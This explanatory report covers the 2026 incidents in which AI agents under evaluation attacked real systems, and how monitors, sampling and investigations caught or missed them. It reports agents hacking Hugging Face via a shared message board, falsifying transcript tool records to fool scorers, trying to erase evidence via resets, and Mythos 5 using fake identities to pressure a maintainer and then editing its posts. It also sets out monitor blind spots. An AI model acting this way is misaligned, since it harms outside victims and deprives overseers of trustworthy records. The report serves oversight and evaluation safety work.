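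OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This fail-closed rule depends on someone answering, so OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody does.

These limits are far shorter than eleven days, but still long given how quickly the agents acted. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared on the message board 29 minutes after a malicious file was uploaded to Hugging Face. If the only alarm had been about that upload, the staff might not have received it in time, so an earlier step, such as the first forbidden connection, has to trigger the alarm.

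According to OpenAI, retrospective tests suggest that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI does not specify which activity that was. The first outside connection came more than three days before the breach, so a monitor that caught it immediately would have given about three days' warning.

A past incident is also an easy test for a monitor. After investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. When it searched old training runs with this knowledge, it found many more cases of cheating and unauthorised communication. But a monitor improved in this way may still miss kinds of behaviour that were not part of the incident.

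A monitor can only raise alarms about activity it reads. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from the company's more capable internal agents (those running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models) was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the reviewers assessed the system as it was on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished expanding it.

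### Estimating what a monitor misses

A fast alarm is evidence only about the escapes a monitor catches. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to review the activity it did not flag. There is too much to read in full, but a random sample is enough.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 agent runs and flags 200, and investigators confirm that 120 of these contained misconduct. That leaves 99,800 unflagged runs. Reviewers pick 2,000 of them at random, read them closely and find misconduct in four. Then:

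missed runs ≈ 99,800 × 4 / 2,000 ≈ 200

share caught ≈ 120 / (120 + 200) ≈ 38%

The evaluators learn from the sample that the monitor probably misses more cases than it catches. Without the sample, they would know only that 60 per cent of the alarms were justified, and nothing about the runs that raised no alarm.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only four runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of missed runs is about 54 to 510, so the monitor catches between 19 and 69 per cent of the runs with misconduct. Even if the reviewers had found no misconduct in the 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. That would be about 150 missed runs, and the monitor might be catching only 44 per cent.

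Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading more runs where they expect trouble, such as those on tasks that no model has solved, and then weighting the results by the size of each group. This makes the estimate for the other runs weaker. If reviewers move half of the sample to the suspicious group and find no problems in the other half, the upper limit on the problem rate among ordinary runs rises from 0.15 to 0.3 per cent.

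The sample has to be random within each group. It can't just be runs that somebody found interesting or that happened to have complete records. It also has to come from all agent activity, including runs that never reached the monitor. A sample of only monitored runs in July would have contained no ExploitGym runs, and the monitor could have appeared almost perfect.

Reviewers must be better at spotting misconduct than the monitor. If they use the same model with the same instructions, they will overlook the same things, and the estimate of missed runs will be too low. At UK AISI's rate of ten minutes per transcript, people would need about 330 hours to read 2,000 runs, or roughly two months of work for one person. A different model could do the first reading, provided people also check a share of the runs it passes. Human and model reviewers both need complete, accurate transcripts, and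 some of the agents in July tried to falsify theirs.

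## METR's investigation of incomplete and falsified transcripts

On 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt arrived at the company to work out what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July. No monitor had read the runs at the time, so the investigators had to rely on the remaining records. The transcripts had gaps and lacked times for individual actions, and agents had falsified parts of them. Wijk and colleagues had to find out how much of the evidence they had before they could draw conclusions about the agents.

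### Transcripts and a copy of the message board

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board in Artifactory. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. It contained roughly 20 million files and folders, 1.2 million of which had names starting with the prefix that agents used to mark their messages.

About 87 per cent of these 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because entries had a length limit and agents had to split longer material. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. They also counted about 63,000 ordinary messages.

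The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, so the investigators often needed the author's transcript to understand them. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their last visit, when they had more transcripts.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for learning how the attack worked, but they are poor evidence of what share of agents joined it. If 100 agents used the board and ten of them attacked Hugging Face, the search would return only those ten and miss the other 90, including any that had refused to take part.

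On their second visit, in early August, the investigators compared these 285 or so transcripts with the board. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and traced only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them.

Fifteen messages are too few for a firm estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4 to 48 per cent if three are traceable and 16 to 68 per cent if six are. OpenAI's larger test narrows the range to about 20 to 30 per cent. So even a set chosen to capture the attack accounted for only a minority of the messages about it.

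For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and the message prefix, and supplied all 1,196 that matched. The unreleased model produced 1,074 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 122. About 180 of the 1,196 were already in the earlier set.

This rule did not depend on whether an agent had joined the attack, so the investigators could estimate what share took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent did. The same calculation on the earlier set would have given close to 100 per cent whatever the true rate was.

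The larger set also changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues' first search for deception missed that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool records. They found this only on the third visit, and it became one of their report's main results.

Even under the new rule, the investigation shows little about what most of the agents did, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and only about 1,200 used the board.

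### Missing pieces and missing times

Many of the gaps came from container resets, which returned an agent's container and its memory to an earlier state. The transcript lost whatever the agent had done since that state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding its own messages there and not remembering sending them. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

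Some agents tried to cause resets to remove evidence from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful reset would have deleted its own record. Their confidence comes mainly from the board, where agents reported repeated failed attempts.

An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early. In one case, a background program started by an agent posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. The container was still running, and the agent probably was too. Missing endings are a particular problem in an evaluation because agents submit their answers at the end. Wijk and colleagues did not establish which cheating methods the agents finally used, partly because of these missing endings. They also do not know why a large share of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

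The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for the actions in between. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking the computer's clock. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 in its transcript and 10:30 at entry 260. Then:

time of entry 220 ≈ 10:00 + 30 minutes × (220 − 200) / (260 − 200) = 10:10

The method assumes every entry took the same amount of time, so a single slow command can make its estimates inaccurate. To test it, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the largest error was about nine hours.

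The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are most accurate where they do. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the investigators had read the time directly from transcripts, and these times were correct to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and these were correct to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not always to decide which agent discovered something first. One falsified record appeared to be older than the board, and the investigators suspect that its time or its place in the transcript was wrong.

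### Falsified tool records

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool records that an agent had deliberately falsified. These records showed a command with output that the command had not produced. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check the transcripts and hoped the falsified records would pass.

Wijk and colleagues report that all the cases they saw were easy to notice. In one, a command that should have printed a word and then paused instead returned a different word immediately. These were tests of a method, and the investigators found no agent that had used it to fake a whole solution.

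The true number is probably higher, since the search that found the 96 transcripts missed at least one agent already known to have falsified records. More agents showed interest in tampering than succeeded at it. At least 20 per cent clearly expressed an interest, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

Falsification that nobody could notice is harder to rule out. Wijk and colleagues argue that tampering that hides its own traces is far beyond the crude tests they saw, and that they would expect to find some cases in between if it had happened. This argument is reasonable, but it works best if agents improve their methods gradually and leave each stage in the surviving records. Wijk and colleagues also saw no messages announcing successful tampering, although they did not search the board thoroughly for them. Comparing the outputs with telemetry that the agents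 could not reach would have been a stronger check.

The agents' reasoning helped expose the false records. An agent would describe the test it was about to run and then celebrate when the wrong output appeared. A search of all the transcripts found no evidence that agents had planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. They seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. Investigators can't count on such openness in future, because an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may be less open.

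### Tracing 100 messages

A folder of transcripts does not show how many are missing. To estimate that, investigators need a second record of the same events without the same gaps. The board could serve as one because agents wrote to it during their runs and Artifactory stored the messages outside their containers. If a reset removed the last hour of a transcript, the messages from that hour survived.

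The investigators first drew 100 random messages from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, which would otherwise have made up most of the sample. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message, and tried other approaches if it found nothing.

It found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it identified the author or the author's script but not the action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message. Finding the action and identifying the source are separate questions, and a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both.

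| Question | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Is the author's transcript in the set? | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Does the transcript contain the action that wrote the message? | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. This is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since the interval starts just below 95%. They also conclude that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board, which is close to the middle of the interval for that figure and consistent with their separate estimate of losses from resets. The sample does not rule out that 14% of the actions are missing, in which case about 8,800 of the 63,000 messages would have no matching action.

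The sample also represents busy agents better than quiet ones. An agent that wrote only five of the 63,000 messages had less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in it. An agent that read the board but never posted could not appear, so dozens of such agents could be missing without affecting the result.

The 99 per cent figure is also partly due to how OpenAI selected the transcripts. OpenAI searched for runs that mentioned the board, and the investigators then checked the set against messages from that board. This check would reveal transcripts that OpenAI had lost or left out, but not misconduct by agents that communicated elsewhere. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators believe this was a small share of the total.

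A second record is also less useful if the agents can alter it. Agents had administrator access to Artifactory by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. A message deleted before the copy could not have appeared in the sample. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and they think agents had little reason to delete them. However, they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

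The agents also doubted that the board was reliable evidence. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Several agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys for checking signatures and had signed 429 messages. The investigators had to use the transcripts to confirm who wrote the unsigned messages.

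### GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about two billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle read the same amount in less than seven minutes.

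They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. In twelve searches of the full set, these agents looked for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or warning them about the attack. The model listed the most relevant entries in each part of a transcript and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a summary. The investigators read selected passages themselves. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credit free of charge.

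The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, again more than the investigators could check. They did not have time to read much of the output from some searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

The investigators caught several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that sorted messages by topic, could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

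Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one run, an agent used stolen logins to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the run did not make clear this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

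GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts was also open to doubt because it was reading about misconduct by copies of itself, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and by agents it had worked with. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but are not confident that they would have. They also worry that reading the transcripts could have made it more inclined to cooperate with those agents.

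This affects some findings much more than others. A person can check a false tool record or a traced message by looking at it. But the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on the model reporting the cases that exist, and a model biased in the agents' favor would report too few. Repeating these searches with a model from another developer would have been useful.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also think the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI agents. Both claims seem true, so the choice is between a fast investigation using AI agents that read unreliably and one done by people that takes years.

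### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had requested about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, or the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators saw only one from before the server rebuild.

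OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

An earlier METR review also gave the developer control over the text. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of its open model gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. That review was narrow in scope too.

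The Hugging Face investigation also fell short of what METR had proposed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted for such thorough investigations.

| Access METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the attack |
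| Complete transcripts or environments | Most activity by agents that used the board from 7 to 13 July |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins in training were out of scope |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not run the unreleased model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. As a result, no one could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

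Critics argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen which period to examine, could edit the result, and could refuse to invite the investigators back. Some wanted a public body with powers like those of air-accident investigators. Others objected that agents had been coordinating since May, so an investigation that began with the July board could not explain how the behaviour started.

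METR argues that OpenAI had no obligation to give outsiders access. METR took no payment, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and returned twice to examine more data. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future influenced their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

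The report deserves considerable trust on the seven questions, because the investigators published their error rates, the gaps in their data and their doubts about their own methods. It is not evidence for OpenAI's account of anything else. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page report appeared on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, so agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation.

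The critics' case is strongest on how the investigators obtained the larger set of transcripts. The investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that reconstructing the rest would take substantial extra time. It repeated the test and collected a more complete set only after the investigators submitted a draft warning that their transcripts covered a minority of the attack. Their measurement may have helped persuade OpenAI, but the company could have refused, because they had no right to the data.

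## Late discovery in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular

Wijk and colleagues had to work from transcripts with gaps and false entries. In other tests in 2026, agents also attacked people and companies outside the exercise, but nobody has reported comparable damage to the transcripts. The evaluators could have found the attacks by reading the records, but did not read them in time. The delay was about three days at UK AISI and, for the earliest known attacks, about three months at Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers.

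### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. Agents had to break into a range and retrieve a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in all.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of these runs, all between 25 and 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. None of the agents escaped from a sandbox, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

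In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts and files. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this without such help. An earlier alarm might also have prevented some of the later actions.

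### An alert about Tor traffic

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This monitoring was separate from the evaluation's own logs and had not been built to watch tests. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. UK AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

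The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so the alarm came between 2 and 3.5 days later. Containment then took an hour, which is 1 or 2 per cent of that time. Stopping the agents in ten minutes instead of an hour would have made little difference, but an alarm on the first day could have prevented most of the activity.

The alarm also depended on luck. The agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions, but its other steps, such as opening accounts and posting comments, probably looked like normal traffic to a site that software engineers use all day. If GitHub had not restricted the agent, the general monitoring might have detected nothing.

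Someone outside UK AISI seems to have noticed first. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and backed up its denial from a second account before UK AISI shut it down. The student presumably could not have known whose agent it was.

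UK AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert manual analysis. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* puts the runs' total at over 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. The alert had pointed to a single test machine, and the review established the extent of the problem. UK AISI is also auditing earlier evaluations for any similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

### Edited posts and an intact transcript

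After someone publicly challenged the code change, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. It also considered continuing under a new identity. An investigator who had only the public pages would have seen the edited version. UK AISI could describe the edits because it had its own transcript of the run.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that organisations should ask whether an agent needs write access to any system that may later serve as evidence. In this test, the agent could rewrite what outsiders saw, but UK AISI does not report any tampering with its own transcripts. This case is therefore milder than OpenAI's, in which agents had falsified tool records inside their transcripts. It still shows that evaluators shouldn't rely on outside websites to record what an agent did there.

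### What "misconfigured" meant at Irregular

UK AISI knew that its agents were online, whereas in the Irregular cases Anthropic believed that they were offline. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

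The open connection led to three incidents in six runs. In four of the runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

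The malicious software package came from another run, by Mythos 5. One of the fifteen outside machines that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that machine to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

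Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest were from April, so they were found 12 to 16 weeks later. Anthropic does not date the others. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

The search succeeded in about a day, which suggests that the discovery came late mainly because nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic had an advantage in July because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. But unintended internet access is an obvious thing to check for in a test that is supposed to be offline.

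### One scenario, several customers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and attacked a real website. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. According to The News, Irregular's spokesperson described this to Reuters as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

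Irregular's 14 August statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, gives more detail on the shared scenario. The model had to help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check such names against real companies and websites, but they missed a little-known real domain. The instructions included the correct addresses inside the simulation, and most runs stayed within it. In a handful of runs, models from several customers targeted the real domain.

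Developers with separate staff and separate test environments give each other some protection, because one may find what another has missed. Suppose each of three developers has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking an open connection. If they check independently:

P(all three overlook it) = 0.3³ = 2.7%

If all three rely on one contractor's check, and the contractor has the same 30 per cent chance of overlooking it, all three will miss it 30 per cent of the time. An outside tester adds a second check only if the developer also keeps checking.

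Incidents are harder to discover when they are rare. Irregular says that these occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 runs would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no incident. Irregular is best placed to notice a pattern because it sees every customer's runs. But it says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to read logs.

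Sharing a contractor did help once Anthropic had found the fault, because Irregular was able to warn OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had built its own faulty environment, the others would have learned much less from Anthropic's discovery.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a September report by NBC News that Google had disclosed unauthorised access by its model to three outside systems, but does not identify who ran the test. Irregular had said in mid-August that all the customers concerned had already commented publicly, so Google's case may have had a different cause. It is too early to count it as further evidence against shared contractors.

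### Who was supposed to read the logs?

| Test | When it happened | How it came to light | Who had the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | 25 to 28 July | A network alert on 28 July | UK AISI, which told OpenAI on 3 August |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | From April | Anthropic searched its transcripts on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | By late July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular, whose findings OpenAI reported |
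| Meta's model at Irregular | By early August | Meta confirmed a news report on 5 August | Irregular ran the environment |

OpenAI found out from the tester in both of its cases. Six days after the alert, it heard what GPT-5.6 Sol had done in UK AISI's ranges. However good its own monitors are, a developer in this position cannot shorten the time to alarm unless the tester either sends it live data or watches the runs.

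Anthropic says that it and Irregular could each have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When two organisations have access to a log and neither has the duty to read it, each can easily assume that the other is reading it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

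The companies also described the fault differently. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, while Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular may well have left the connection open, but that does not explain why its customers failed to notice what their own models were doing.

Sharing logs after an incident is also a problem because they may contain private data about victims or details of an attack. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. Irregular recommends setting up such arrangements in advance. An agreement for an outsourced test could also specify who reads the records during the run, how long each side keeps them and whom to call at night.

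One critic of Irregular's statement told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gives no dates, does not say who is responsible for the repairs and gives no criteria for checking them. Without the dates of the attacks, outsiders cannot work out the time to alarm for Irregular's other customers.

### Days against months

The alert came while UK AISI's agents were still running, early enough to stop them. Anthropic searched its transcripts long after the April runs had ended, so it could only help the victims repair the damage. One victim had been exposed for up to 16 weeks without knowing it. The faulty environment had also remained in use, so further runs could hit the same domain. OpenAI's delay in July was between these two, at about eleven and a half days.

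Even a delay of days would have been too long for the malicious package. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that such an attack can spread beyond its immediate target through automated scanners and other machines that install the package.

### Finding six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's habit of reviewing a sample of transcripts works well for common misbehaviour. If UK AISI had read 20 of its 122 runs at random, it would have had an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. Anthropic had only six bad runs among 141,006. If reviewers read a random share f of the runs, then:

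P(at least one bad run in the sample) = 1 − (1 − f)⁶

A 1 per cent sample gives a chance of about 6 per cent, and a 10 per cent sample gives 47 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewers would have to read 39 per cent of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts.

Reading everything with an automated monitor brings back the problem of false alarms. Irregular points out that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do suspicious things, and most existing monitors flag these legitimate actions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a monitor would raise about 1,410 false alarms to find six real cases. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about six weeks.

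This objection is much weaker for a test that should be offline, because any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent is doing or believes. A simple rule on network logs could have flagged the first connection, with few false alarms. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July 2026 research agenda, recommends keeping enough network telemetry and transcripts to identify such violations promptly.

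When agents are meant to have internet access, the monitor has to account for the scope of their task. UK AISI's agents had permission to download tools, and GitHub hosts many of them. The monitor would have to distinguish reading from writing as well as check a list of approved websites, because an agent can download a program and post a malicious change on the same site.

### Realistic measurement and live monitoring

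UK AISI used permissive settings for two reasons. Real attackers use the internet, so an agent without it may look less dangerous than it is, and the developers' cyber classifiers hide what the underlying model can do. Irregular likewise argues that some scenarios are unrealistic offline. This argument is serious because an evaluation that understates a model's abilities could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards.

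Critics thought the outcome was predictable. Willison (2026) was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets once the classifiers were off, but had not expected them to run without any network sandboxing. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security researcher Bruce Schneier was more favourable.

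In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the existing way of testing indefensible because nobody was watching the agents and it was unclear whether anyone could have stopped them. He notes that UK AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI's disclosure. But he considers the actual harm negligible and the press coverage excessive.

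Martin is right about monitoring, and his view is compatible with UK AISI's case for realism, because a monitor that only observes does not affect the measurement. A monitor that ends a run when the agent attacks someone outside the test does cut the measurement short, but the evaluator has no right to continue the run to complete it.

UK AISI largely accepts this. It says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

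Clearer instructions would have helped, but would not have reliably prevented the misbehavior. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible within its limits, though agents misbehaved in some runs without these errors.

Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the GitHub attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 samples. Adding a section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25, so a monitor would still have been needed to catch the remaining attacks.

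The replays also show why a live monitor should not depend on the agent's reasoning. Models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's reasoning, which network telemetry does not include, made its actions look justified.

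UK AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to flag or block out-of-scope actions. It will also require a justification for internet access, control that access more finely, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

Anthropic has asked all organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar rules. Their tests should be offline by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. A monitor given the test's scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and should alert a person and end the run if the model leaves that scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which this happens. Anthropic does not specify who must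 keep the logs or for how long, so its partners still have to agree on both.

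## Independent recording and tamper-evident logs

The agent under test may control the machine that produces the logs, in which case agreeing on who keeps them is not enough. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bench that deals with part of this problem. The researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) that run on a user's computer and can use its files, command line and messaging accounts.

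### A fresh machine for every test

Pirch and colleagues installed each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and saved a snapshot of the clean installation. Before each attack they restored the snapshot, so that nothing left over from one run could affect the next, then started the agent and attached a monitor. They counted the attack as successful if the monitor detected the target event, such as a write to a protected file, within a time limit, and as failed otherwise.

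The monitor used eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system). A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a monitor there can record the request.

When an agent runs a script, the kernel events include details that the transcript omits, such as the files the script opened, the programs it started and the addresses it contacted. They also capture temporary changes. For example, a script could overwrite a settings file and restore it a second later, and an evaluator who only compared the file before and after the run would find no difference.

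Kernel events don't show why an agent took an action, though. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same in these events as one writing malware. Their tool therefore also records the agent's exchanges with its model. In one test, an agent building a program followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model concluded that these did not fit the agent's task.

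The agents' own logs would have been a poor substitute for the monitor, because attackers could tamper with the log files of every agent except Nanobot. But if the monitor crashed, it would record nothing, and the test would count the attack as a failure even if it had succeeded. The evaluators need a separate sign that the monitor is working, such as a heartbeat signal.

### Subprocesses, containers and scheduled jobs

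An eBPF monitor of this kind attaches to one process. If that process starts another, the monitor may miss what the new one does. When the agent starts a container through Docker, the Docker service becomes the parent of the container's processes, so a monitor that follows only the agent's descendants will miss them.

Pirch and colleagues closed both gaps by watching every system call that creates a process and all Docker-related commands on the machine. They report that this covered every combination of agents, sub-agents and containerised tools in their tests.

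Actions that start after an agent has stopped are harder to trace back to it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a job to the system's scheduler, which runs it an hour later. The job then contacts an outside machine. AgentSight would miss this because it follows the agent's process tree and looks for actions within half a second of a model's reply.

Bao and colleagues' tool instead labels what the agent touches. A file the agent writes carries the label, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits it. In their test, the label linked the scheduled job's network connection to the conversation that caused it. They tried only two such cases and did not measure how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should.

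An evaluator who gives each agent its own virtual machine can use a simpler method: record every process on that machine and treat them all as relevant. This produces more data, but it doesn't leave out any process because of which parent process started it.

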